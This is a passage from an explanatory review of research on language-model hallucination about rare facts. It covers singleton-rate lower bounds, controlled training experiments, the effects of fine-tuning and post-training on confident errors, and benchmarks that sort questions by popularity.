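where M is the largest number of wrong answers that any question has. This model memorizes every answer in its training text. On an unseen question, it abstains as often as the text would and otherwise picks an answer at random. The term sr/(M + 1) accounts for its lucky guesses, which are one in 365 for birthdays, and 13/√N is another margin for chance. The upper bound is not a limit on how badly other models can do. A model that forgets or garbles what it has read can have a much higher error rate.

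For birthdays, both W and M are 364. The table shows the bounds for a singleton rate of 0.2 and perfect calibration.

| Training examples (N) | 2/W | Chance margin in lower bound | Lower bound | Upper bound for the memorizing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.005 | 0.118 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 100 million | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 10 billion | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

With 100 million examples, a calibrated model must answer at least 18% of questions falsely, and the memorizing model answers about 20% falsely. With one million examples, the lower bound is 8% because the margin for chance is wider. The singleton rate is the same, so the lower bound does not mean that models trained on less data hallucinate less. Below about 330,000 examples, the margin is so wide that the lower bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

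### Seen once and never seen

In this theorem, the singletons are evidence of how many facts the model never saw, just as species C and D were evidence of birds that the birdwatcher had not yet seen. The theorem does not imply that models hallucinate about the singletons themselves. The memorizing model gets all of those right, and its errors are all about facts it never saw. For example, a model could in principle learn a shopkeeper's birthday from one obituary in the training text, but it can only guess the birthday of another shopkeeper whose obituary was not in the text.

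In the abstract of their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues write that "facts lacking repeated support in training data" lead to unavoidable errors. This wording is misleading, because a model can in principle avoid errors about facts in its training text. Real models may well forget much of what they read only once. If so, their error rates will be above the theorem's minimum, but the theorem can't be used to calculate by how much.

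### Later training and abstention

The bound matters only for models that are close to calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that this should be true of base models, which have been pretrained to predict text but not yet trained as chatbots. Suppose the responses above the threshold make up 70% of a model's output but only 60% of the training text. Scaling down their probabilities would improve the model's predictions. Pretraining minimizes prediction error, so it should already have made this adjustment, leaving δ close to zero.

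OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and Vempala reprint, provide some evidence for this. In the charts, the model is well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. However, the charts cover multiple-choice questions, and Kalai and Vempala point out that their theorem requires a different kind of calibration, that of generated text.

A model can avoid hallucinating without violating the bound by abstaining. Suppose a model correctly answers every question it saw in training and abstains on the rest, so it never hallucinates. With a singleton rate of 0.2, answers to unseen questions would make up about 20% of new text, but this model abstains instead, so its δ is about 0.2. Subtracting δ from the singleton rate leaves a lower bound of at most zero, which is consistent with the model making no errors.

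Pretraining on text with more abstentions would not by itself produce a model that abstains at the right times. People write "I don't know" when they themselves don't know the answer, and a calibrated base model learns how often they do this for a given question. That frequency doesn't depend on whether the model's own training text contained the answer. To abstain when it didn't, the model has to depart from the text it was trained to imitate, and later training can teach it to do so.

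The title of the 2023 paper therefore sounds stronger than its result. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives the example of a system that avoids hallucinating by answering only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Vempala said in a talk about the work that later training could in principle eliminate hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still hallucinate because most tests reward guessing.

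### Facts with some pattern

The theorem also assumes that a question gives no clue to its answer, which is true of birthdays but not of most things people ask about. A model that has never read about a French painter can guess that she was born in Paris and will sometimes be right. It can often infer a person's sex or native language from a name. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that such patterns weaken their bound. For example, if many people eat the same lunch every day, a model can learn their habits and make fewer errors about them.

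The bound is also weaker when there are fewer plausible wrong answers. With ten, the term 2/W is 0.2, which alone cancels a singleton rate of 20%. For a yes-or-no question, W is 1 and the bound is always negative. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions without abstention, but it depends on how well the model can classify the answers and doesn't involve the singleton rate.

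Other simplifications could make the real error rate higher or lower. Kalai and colleagues expect mistakes in training text, and the many ways of stating most facts, to increase hallucination, but Kalai and Vempala suggest that having several facts in one document might reduce it. Real text also contains many copies. If three websites reprint an obituary, its facts are no longer singletons, but the number of unrecorded birthdays stays the same. Developers remove many duplicates, so the singleton rate depends partly on how they do it.

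### Published references

The theory has the most trouble explaining invented references to books and articles, which have been one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Even an uncited paper usually appears in several places, so the singleton rate for references should be low, and the theorem then implies a minimum hallucination rate at or near zero.

Kalai and colleagues concede this and point out that it does not contradict a lower bound, since a model's error rate can be higher than the bound. They suggest that poor representation may be the cause, as it is with the trigram model. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. Kalai and Vempala had earlier suggested limited capacity as a cause, since the network has to fit references into the same weights as everything else it learns.

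Both explanations are plausible, but neither is quantified. Testing them would require an estimate of how badly a particular network distinguishes real references from false ones, which the singleton rate does not provide. The case also shows that a model may not learn a fact even when the training text repeats it a few times. The theory separates facts that appear once from facts that appear more often because Turing's estimate does, but there is no reason to expect a model's memory to improve sharply at the second mention.

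### What follows for a tail category

Suppose researchers divide a set of birthdays into head, torso and tail and measure the error rate for each. If the tail has a higher singleton rate than the head, the theorem predicts a higher minimum error rate for a calibrated base model on tail questions, provided they come up as often as they do in tail text. This agrees with the observation that models seldom get Einstein's birthday or a capital city wrong. But the theorem gives only a minimum, so it does not predict the actual error rate or how quickly errors should decline as a fact goes from two mentions to ten or a hundred.

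The way a tester picks the questions can also make the measured error rate differ from the singleton rate. Suppose the singleton rate for tail birthdays is 20%, and a tester picks 1,000 obscure people from a register, 600 of whom have no birthday in the training text. A model that remembers the other 400 birthdays and always answers will get about 598 wrong, an error rate of 60%, or three times the singleton rate. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which weights questions by how often they come up in text, whereas the tester weighted every person equally. If the tester had picked only people whose birthdays are in the training text, the same model would have made no errors.

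The theorem is also weaker for small categories. If the training text contains 50,000 statements of a certain kind, the chance margin is about 0.45, so the theorem gives no minimum error rate unless the singleton rate is higher than that. The true error rate may still be close to the singleton rate, but the proof does not guarantee it.

Outsiders usually know neither the singleton rate nor δ for commercial chatbots. Page views and citation counts can indicate which subjects are more obscure, but not what fraction of the statements in a training text appear only once. Estimating δ requires samples of the training text and the probabilities the model assigns to them. An error rate of 30% on a chatbot's tail questions therefore neither confirms nor refutes the theorem. Researchers who control the training data can measure both quantities, and Kalai and colleagues say that follow-up experiments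 by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted relationship.

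## Experiments that change the training data

Researchers who write the training text can control how often each fact appears, train a model on it, and count the model's false statements. Miao and Kearns (2025) did this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* to test the relationship behind Kalai and Vempala's lower bound. They varied the singleton rate and miscalibration separately to see how each affected hallucination.

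### Changing the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns's simplest models were bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence from the one before it. The models learned from 10,000 statements about films in the IMDb database, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. To control the singleton rate, Miao and Kearns copied each statement a random number of times and drew the training text from the copies. The number of copies followed a Pareto distribution, which gives most statements few copies and a handful many. By changing the distribution's shape, they could produce anything from a text full of repeats to one in which almost every statement appeared once.

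A bigram model hallucinates by joining parts of different films. After the genre "drama", it picks a year that followed "drama" somewhere in the training text, even if that year belonged to a different film. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of singletons, from about 0% with none to about 50% when every statement was a singleton.

At a singleton rate of 100%, the bound allows a 50% hallucination rate only if miscalibration is at least about 44 percentage points, so these models were poorly calibrated. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. However, they used the bound as a guide and did not check it strictly, because the exact relationship varied with model type, model size and the data. Their results support the predicted direction of the effect but don't give a formula for turning a singleton rate into a hallucination rate.

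### Changing miscalibration

Miao and Kearns then made the model overconfident about part of the same training text by counting some of the statements an extra time. This adds no new films, so the singleton rate of the original sample and what it implies about the missing facts stay the same. Counting 312 statements twice halved the hallucination rate in some cases, with the largest effects at high singleton rates. They describe 312 as about 6% of the training text, which fits the 5,000 statements mentioned in one caption but not the 10,000 in their main description. Counting every statement twice had no effect, because all the probabilities stayed the same.

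They also tried this with transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. They fine-tuned (trained further) two sizes of T5 and two of GPT-2, both older models, on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower rates again led to less hallucination. In the smaller T5 model, at a singleton rate of 28%, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times towards the end of training reduced hallucination by about 40%.

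The same repetition made GPT-2 hallucinate more. GPT-2 improved only when the repetition came at the start of training, and then by 8–10%. Early repetition did not lower T5's final hallucination rate. Most current chatbots share GPT-2's basic design, so the 40% reduction is probably a poor guide to how repetition would affect them.

The reduction is also weak evidence about answers to specific questions, because Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in biographies the model generated freely. A model can do better on this measure just by writing more often about the few people it has learned well. When they prompted the smaller T5 model for a particular person's details, its error rate stayed about the same after the training data was repeated, but would have kept falling slowly without the repetition. Miao and Kearns see their results as a reason not to remove every duplicate from training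 text. Keeping some duplicates may reduce false statements in free writing, but it would not necessarily improve answers about obscure people.

The work also produced a version of the bound that a developer could use in practice. Kalai and Vempala's miscalibration term depends on the true distribution of facts, which nobody knows for real text. Miao and Kearns replaced it with a comparison between the model and its training text:

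hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − √(D/2) − margins for chance and for sparse facts

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, calculated after grouping statements by the probability the model assigns them. In the bigram experiments, D rose and fell with true miscalibration.

### How often a model needs to see a fact

Kalai and Vempala suggested that networks may invent references partly because they lack the capacity to store them all. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a network can store. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented biographies, choosing each person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and sex at random. Specifying each person's details takes 47.6 bits, where a bit is the information in one coin toss. They calculated how many bits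 a trained model had stored per parameter, or weight, from the probabilities it gave to the correct details.

After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models could store about 2 bits per parameter, almost regardless of their depth or width, and after 100 exposures, about 1 bit. At these rates, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the details of about 4.2 million people after 1,000 exposures and 2.1 million after 100, ignoring the space needed for names. An exposure is one appearance of a fact in any wording, so a single pass through the training text can contain many exposures to the same fact. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that one pass through Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, might include the capital of the United States a million times.

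Even the rarer facts in these experiments appeared a hundred times, which would be a lot for a fact like a shopkeeper's birthday. Storage kept improving well beyond the first hundred exposures, so a sharp change at the second mention seems unlikely. The results don't show how well a model recalls a fact it has seen only two or five times.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. If so, a lack of space is probably not the main reason that large models get obscure facts wrong. Models would still need to see each fact enough times to store it, and other text can interfere. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as models trained without junk. Even after seeing each fact 1,000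 times, they stored somewhat less than the junk-free models did after 100. Adding a special token to the start of every useful passage reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold. A web address such as wikipedia.org might have the same effect in real training text. This experiment shows that worthless text can crowd out useful facts, but it doesn't show that famous facts crowd out obscure ones.

Whether the wording varies between exposures also matters. In earlier work, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model trained repeatedly on the same biography could memorize it word for word and still fail almost every question about it. If three websites reprint an obituary, a model trained on all three sees the same wording three times.

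Differences between model designs also showed up mainly for the rarer facts. Llama and Mistral, two newer designs, stored about as much as GPT-2 after 1,000 exposures, but up to 1.3 times less after 100. A test of well-known facts could easily miss this difference.

### What invented facts can show

Experiments with invented facts give good evidence about causes. In real text, obscure people differ from famous ones in more than how often they appear. For example, they may share a name with several other people or appear only in badly scanned newspapers. In an invented world, the researcher chooses at random which people the text mentions often, and so can attribute a difference in errors to frequency. The researcher also has a complete list of the true facts and can recognize every false statement. Kandpal and colleagues tested causation more realistically by removing documents from real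 training text and retraining a model.

Experiments with invented facts are much weaker evidence about how often the most capable models hallucinate. Miao and Kearns found the 50% rate using bigram models and lists of film details. Models that looked further back in the sequence hallucinated less on the same kind of data. The transformers in both sets of experiments had fewer than a billion parameters and no training to abstain. Real facts also follow patterns that let a model guess better than chance, and random biographies exclude those patterns by design.

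### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) used real facts and a larger model, Google's PaLM 2-S, to study what happens when fine-tuning teaches a model facts that it did not learn in its original training. To do this, the researchers had to work out which facts the model already knew.

They put each question to the model with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's answer when it always chose the most probable next token, and 16 more answers sampled with some randomness. This produced 170 answers per question.

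| Category | Correct answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All 10 top answers | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Some of the 10 top answers | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | No top answers, but at least one sampled answer | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
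| Unknown | None of the 170 | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

Whether a fact counts as weakly known or unknown depends on the number of attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of answering correctly on each attempt, 160 independent samples will all miss the answer about 20% of the time, and 16 samples will all miss it about 85% of the time. Gekhman and colleagues saw this effect when they used fewer sets of examples. The fine-tuned model then answered more of the supposedly unknown questions correctly, so some of them can't have been unknown.

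If one correct answer in 170 is enough to count as knowledge, a lucky guess can also count. Only 5% of the questions about which country a place is in counted as unknown, compared with 53% of those about where a person was born. There are fewer countries than birthplaces to guess from, though the model may well have learned more about countries too.

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions and answers, varying the share that were unknown. The model learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones. Performance was best after 5 to 10 passes through the set. At that point the model had learned few of the unknown answers, and leaving them out of the set made almost no difference. After 50 passes, it had learned all of them and did worse on other questions. In a linear fit, test accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for each 10% of the set made up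 of unknown facts that the model had learned.

Accuracy fell most when every fine-tuning example was unknown to the model. On highly known test questions, it was 96% at the best stopping point and 56% after 50 passes, while accuracy on unknown ones rose from under 1% to 3%. In the main experiments, accuracy also fell on types of question that did not appear in the fine-tuning set. The experiment can't show whether the model had lost its earlier answers or still stored them but failed to produce them.

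Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" had a very different effect. When half the training set was unknown and training stopped at the best point, the ordinary model answered every test question and got 43% right. The model trained to abstain answered 59% of the questions and got 62% of those right. Across all questions, its accuracy was 7 points lower, at 36%, but its error rate was 22% instead of 57%. Both results held up fairly well over 50 passes.

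*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang et al., 2024) reached a related conclusion. As Gekhman and colleagues summarize it, when a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, its response resembles the responses in its fine-tuning data to questions it couldn't answer. The model tends to give specific names and dates if those responses give them, and to abstain if they abstain. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, but they report that Meta also took care to match the fine-tuning examples for its Llama 3 models to the models' existing knowledge.

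### Post-training and confident errors

Developers turn a base model into a chatbot through several stages of post-training. They usually start by fine-tuning it on good responses, then use preference training to make preferred responses more probable than rejected ones. Some also use reinforcement learning to reward answers that pass an automatic check. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how these stages affect confident errors, which they define as wrong answers whose tokens have an average probability of at least 95%.

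The study used 22,267 questions, more than half from PopQA, a test that records each subject's Wikipedia page views. Across five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each, and the post-trained versions made between 560 and 2,061 each. Tülu 3, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1, provides more detail because its developers released the model after each stage of post-training.

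| Stage of Tülu 3 | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After preference training | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Between the base model and the final model, confident errors became almost 14 times as common and confident correct answers nearly four times as common. The share of confident answers that were wrong about tripled.

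Confident errors can rise while the overall error rate stays the same, for example when the probability a model gives a wrong answer rises from 40% to 96%. Huang and colleagues also report inconsistent figures. In one table, post-training reduces Mistral-7B's accuracy from 52% to 42%, while in another its accuracy rises on both sets of questions. They give the increase in Qwen3-8B's confident errors as 35-fold in one place and tenfold in another, so the size of this increase is uncertain.

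Part of the increase comes from the special formatting that marks a chat. Llama-3-8B made 18 confident errors as a base model and 637 after post-training, but the post-trained model made only 108 when Huang and colleagues removed this formatting. Removing it eliminated about 85% of the increase for Llama-3-8B, two-thirds for Qwen3-8B and half for Mistral-7B. The researchers nevertheless attribute most of the increase to changes in the model's weights.

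They also checked whether the true answer ranked close behind the wrong one the model gave. For 500 confident errors from each of two models, they ranked every possible first token by probability and found the rank of the true answer's first token.

| Model and test | Median rank of true answer | In the top five | Below the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PopQA | 42 | 21% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 6 | 46% | 8% |
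| Qwen-8B, PopQA | 16 | 28% | 19% |
| Qwen-8B, TriviaQA | 5 | 56% | 6% |

Huang and colleagues use TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, to represent better-known facts. The true answer to these questions was often among the model's leading candidates, so the model had probably retained something about it. On PopQA, the true answer was often far down the list, which suggests that choosing differently among the top few candidates would seldom help. The comparison is rough because PopQA includes some popular subjects and the two tests contain different kinds of questions.

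The true answer ranked first in only 4.1% of the base model's confident errors, about the same as the 3.8% after post-training. Post-training therefore may not have lowered the rank of the true answers, although Huang and colleagues describe them as "suppressed". The model may never have learned these answers well, and post-training may only have made it more confident in the wrong ones.

When the researchers sampled new answers to questions that Mistral-7B had confidently answered wrong, the model repeated the same false answer 68% of the time and gave the correct one about 7% of the time. Repeating an answer is therefore weak evidence that a post-trained model knows the answer.

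The comparisons between released models can't isolate what causes the overconfidence, because each stage changes both the data and the training method. In a more controlled test, Huang and colleagues gave a post-trained Mistral-7B ten more passes of preference training. The first pass barely changed its number of confident errors, from 1,615 to 1,630. Between the first and eighth passes, confident errors rose to 2,409 and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. Standard preference training keeps rewarding a wider gap between the preferred and rejected responses, however wide it already is. Capping that reward prevented the damage from the extra training. After eight passes with the cap, the model made 1,559 confident errors and its accuracy was still 47.6%.

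## Short-answer tests sorted by rarity

To measure how often models are wrong about real but obscure films or people, researchers collect thousands of short questions with known answers, estimate how rare each fact is, and compare the error rates for common and rare facts. Three early tests, from 2022 and 2023, each measured rarity differently. The models are now old, but researchers still use the tests' methods.

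### Counting documents

The most direct method is to count the training documents from which a model could have learned each answer. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, took questions from the existing collections TriviaQA and Natural Questions and identified the main name in each question and answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. Tagging the names in 2.1 terabytes of text took a 128-processor machine about three weeks.

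BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when ten training documents mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. The prompts did not include the option of declining to answer, so most of the other responses were probably wrong answers rather than refusals.

The researchers read a sample of 300 documents that mentioned both names and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. A count of ten therefore means that about three documents give the answer. Counting documents with both names still predicted accuracy better than counting those with one. When fewer than five documents mentioned both names, the number that mentioned only the subject, or only the answer, did not predict accuracy. A model can apparently be trained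 on many documents about a subject without learning a rare fact about it.

Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with a count of zero because they assumed the tagging software had missed something. This probably also removed some facts the models had never seen, which are the subject of Kalai and colleagues' theorem.

The researchers looked at people's accuracy on Natural Questions to check whether questions about rare facts are harder. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest supporting documents, where the models were least accurate. This suggests that the questions were not harder, although the people could read the relevant Wikipedia text and the models could not.

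To test whether the documents were the cause, the researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band, deleted every document that supported any of them, and trained a second model on the remaining 70% or so of the text. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many supporting documents. On questions that had only a few, both models did poorly, so the deletions made little difference. This is good evidence that repetition in real text causes a model to learn a fact, but little evidence about differences within the tail, where the original model had little knowledge to lose.

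### Counting page views

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured rarity by the monthly Wikipedia page views of each question's subject instead of by document counts. Their test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions. They drew facts at random from Wikidata and turned them into questions using one template for each of 16 relations. For example, the template for film directors is "Who was the director of [film title]?"

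GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model family at the time, answered 35% of the questions correctly, and the open model GPT-Neo 20B answered 25%. On the 4,000 least popular questions, they scored 19% and 16%. These figures imply that GPT-3 got about 41% of the other 10,000 questions right and GPT-Neo about 29%, so GPT-3 led by about 12 points on the more popular questions but only 3 on the least popular ones.

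Mallen and colleagues concluded that making models larger mostly improves their knowledge of popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend in BLOOM's accuracy on rare questions and estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as BLOOM, to answer such questions well. Both conclusions came from models of 2022, and the second assumes that the trend across model sizes continues far beyond the largest model tested.

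### Three bands of popularity

Head-to-Tail, the test by Sun and colleagues, has 18,171 questions about films, books, academic subjects and the general facts in DBpedia. An equal number come from the head, torso and tail. Models could answer "unsure", so the results separate wrong answers from abstentions. The table gives the results for GPT-4 and Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Partly wrong answers count as wrong, and the last column is calculated from the other figures.

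| Model and band | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Attempted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40% | 23% | 36% | 37% |
| GPT-4, torso | 33% | 20% | 47% | 37% |
| GPT-4, tail | 19% | 16% | 65% | 46% |
| Llama 2 (70B), head | 16% | 30% | 54% | 65% |
| Llama 2 (70B), torso | 13% | 33% | 54% | 71% |
| Llama 2 (70B), tail | 6% | 39% | 55% | 86% |

GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers about little-known subjects than about famous ones because it abstained much more often. When it did answer, a larger share of its answers about little-known subjects were wrong. Llama 2 abstained at about the same rate however well known the subject was, so its overall error rate was higher for subjects it knew less about. Sun and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on whether a model can tell what it doesn't know.

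The pattern also varied by subject. Among the questions GPT-4 attempted, its error rate rose from 20% in the head to 57% in the tail for films, but fell from 52% to 42% for books. GPT-4 answered only 29% of the questions about little-known books, and these may have been the ones it was most likely to get right.

### Where the tail begins

The three tests define rare questions in ways that are hard to compare.

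| Test | Rarity measure | Questions counted as rare |
|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | Training documents that mention both the subject and the answer | Those with fewer than 100 documents |
| PopQA | Monthly page views of the subject | No fixed cut-off, but separate results for the 4,000 least popular |
| Head-to-Tail | Votes or similar activity where available, otherwise the amount of recorded information | Those about subjects in the last third of total popularity |

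The error rate for the tail depends on how many subjects the tester includes in it. Suppose a tester sorts subjects by popularity, divides them into ten equal groups, and finds error rates of 80, 70, 60, 50, 40, 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10%, from the least popular group to the most popular. The tail's error rate is 80% if it includes only the least popular group, and 60% if it includes the five least popular.

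| Share of subjects in each band | Error rate at the bottom | Error rate at the top | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 80% | 10% | 70 points |
| Three tenths | 70% | 15% | 55 points |
| Half | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

The model and its answers are the same in every row, yet one tester could correctly report an error rate of 80% on rare subjects and another a rate of 60%.

The Head-to-Tail rule can make the tail even larger. In this example, DBpedia's tail would cover about the lowest eight groups, with an error rate of 47%, and IMDb's would cover nearly the whole catalogue, with an average error rate of 40%.

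A cut-off based on a share of subjects also depends on which subjects are listed. The least popular tenth of people with Wikipedia pages are much better known than the least popular tenth of people in a town register. A cut-off based on a fixed number of documents avoids this problem, but it depends on the size of the training text. If one model's text is ten times larger than another's and otherwise similar, a fact with 50 supporting documents in the smaller text might have 500 in the larger one and no longer count as rare. Publishing the error rate and boundaries of every popularity group lets readers choose their own cut-off.

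### What models say when they are wrong

Error rates don't show whether wrong answers follow a pattern. Ni and colleagues compared wrong answers with the correct ones for three kinds of question: who directed a film, who performed a song, and where a basketball player was born. They measured popularity by the number of Wikidata sitelinks.

Depending on the kind of question, about 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers named someone or something better known than the correct answer. Between 20% and 40% named something that appears alongside the question's subject in more Wikipedia articles than the correct answer does, such as a film's producer instead of its director. Most of the wrong answers fell into at least one of these groups. GPT-4 made what looks like a similar error in Head-to-Tail. Asked where the computer scientist Josef Kittler received his doctorate, it named the University of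 Surrey, where he is a professor, instead of Cambridge.

The median number of sitelinks gives a less uniform picture.

| Question | Correct answer | ChatGPT's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Film's director | 21 | 5 |
| Song's performer | 31.5 | 39 |
| Player's birthplace | 75 | 186 |

For films, the typical wrong answer was much less well known than the correct one, though a substantial minority were better known. The preference for famous answers was strongest for birthplaces, where ChatGPT was least accurate and named the same cities so often that only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct. This does not necessarily show that fame misled the model, because more players come from large cities than from small towns, so a large city is also the best guess for someone who knows nothing about a player.

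Ni and colleagues also found that the models were often confident in their wrong answers, assigning an average probability of 0.77 to the words of a wrong answer across six models and the three kinds of question. For films and songs, ChatGPT tended to be more confident in a wrong answer the more often it appeared alongside the subject in Wikipedia, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.66, but for birthplaces there was almost no correlation. For films, this correlation was weaker in the open models, though among the Qwen2.5 models it was no weaker at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion. When the researchers used popularity to correct the confidence scores, the average for wrong answers fell to 0.25. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and Huang and colleagues' finding that post-training increases confident errors suggests that the size of the effect depends on how developers train a model.

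### Facts from smaller Wikipedias

Another way to sort facts by rarity is by language, since some languages have much less text than others. In *FactNet*, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) linked Wikidata facts to supporting passages in 316 language editions of Wikipedia and grouped the languages into three tiers. Tier 1 contains widely used languages such as English, German and Chinese, and Tier 3 contains those with the fewest resources. They tested two models on 2,000 of the facts.

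| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.4% | 35.7% | 44.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 27.8% | 39.2% | 48.3% |

The table's caption describes these as attempted error rates, but the same 22.4% appears as a share of all questions in a breakdown by type of fact. The two measures differ little because both models declined only 2% to 4% of questions. Neither model declined questions much more often in Tier 3, unlike GPT-4 in the tail of Head-to-Tail. However, the prompts differed, since Sun and colleagues explicitly offered "unsure" as an answer and Shen and colleagues asked plain questions.

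Shen and colleagues built the questions from English labels rather than asking them in each language, so the figures mostly reflect where the facts are documented, not how well the models understand other languages. The tiers are a rough measure of rarity, since many famous people also have pages in small Wikipedias. The rise from 22% to 44% probably reflects a larger share of locally known subjects in Tier 3, but confirming this would require page views or document counts.

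### Absent facts and failed recall

A model can give a wrong answer because it lacks a fact or because it fails to recall it. The difference matters to developers because more training text might fix the first problem but not necessarily the second.

One way to find failed recall is to ask for the same fact in several ways. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) did this with more than 30,000 prompts to a small version of Llama 2. The model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics". But when asked "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field?", it replied that this was unclear from the biographical information provided. The researchers treat a fact as known when the model answers correctly under one wording and not under another.

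They then examined the model's internal calculations. The model processes text through 32 layers in sequence, and researchers can estimate which word it would output if it stopped at any of them. At the best-performing layer, the correct answer ranked first in an average of 78% of successful attempts but only 31% of failed ones. In most failures, the correct answer apparently never ranked first, though in some it rose in the ranking partway through the layers and then fell.

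Page views were only weakly related to these failures. But Jiang and colleagues also counted uncertain and irrelevant replies as failures, and only about half of the failures they classified by hand gave a wrong answer. A model can also guess correctly under one wording, so some of the "known" facts may not have been known.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, all released in 2025. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it about a hundred words of the original article, ending just before the answer, and had it complete the sentence. They also tried ending the same passage with a question. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's graded responses to either version were correct.

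A fact counted as known only if the model passed a stricter test without the article, answering each of four questions correctly in more than half of its responses. Two questions asked for the fact in the article's order, such as where the band Oasis played its first concert, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club. The researchers ran these questions with and without "thinking", in which a model writes out intermediate text before answering.

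The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 26–34% of them without thinking. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of pages. Calderon and colleagues give recall as a share of stored facts, but the table shows it as a share of all facts.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least-viewed fifth | Most-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Not stored | 5.5% | 0.5% |
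| Stored, but not recalled without thinking | 35% | 15% |
| Stored, but not recalled even with thinking | 16% | 4% |

By this measure, most of the model's failures on the less popular facts are failures of recall. Thinking fixed more than half of them, even though none of the questions required combining several facts. Small models, by contrast, have not stored many of the facts. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, lacked 85% of them at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. Larger models can evidently store many more facts without recalling them reliably.

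The difference between storage and recall is probably smaller than it looks, because a fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as recalled only if it passes all four questions. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, 99% of facts would count as stored and only 66% as recalled. The stricter rule also widens the gap in recall between popular and less popular facts. Chances of 96% and 89% on a single question become 85% and 63% on all four, roughly Gemini 3 Pro's recall rates for popular and less popular facts. These calculations overstate the effect, because a model that answers one question about a fact will usually answer the others.

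The effect of thinking is further evidence for failed recall. In the models designed for it, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, and at most 20% of those that were not stored. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored. However, a model probably comes closer to knowing the stored facts even without thinking, for example by failing only one of the four questions, so it needs to improve less to know them.

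The passage in the storage test might also help a model infer an answer it never stored, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable answers. More importantly, every fact came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that these facts are relatively prominent. The shopkeeper's birthday is much rarer than anything in the test, so a model that gets it wrong is more likely never to have stored it. The results therefore suggest that failed recall explains many errors about less popular encyclopaedia facts, but they provide little evidence about facts that appeared once or not at all. AA-Omniscience covers newer models but doesn't sort its questions by rarity, so it can't show whether the recall gap has since narrowed.

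### Other differences between common and rare questions

Questions about rare facts can differ from questions about common ones in ways that affect the error rate but are unrelated to how often the facts appeared in the model's training data.

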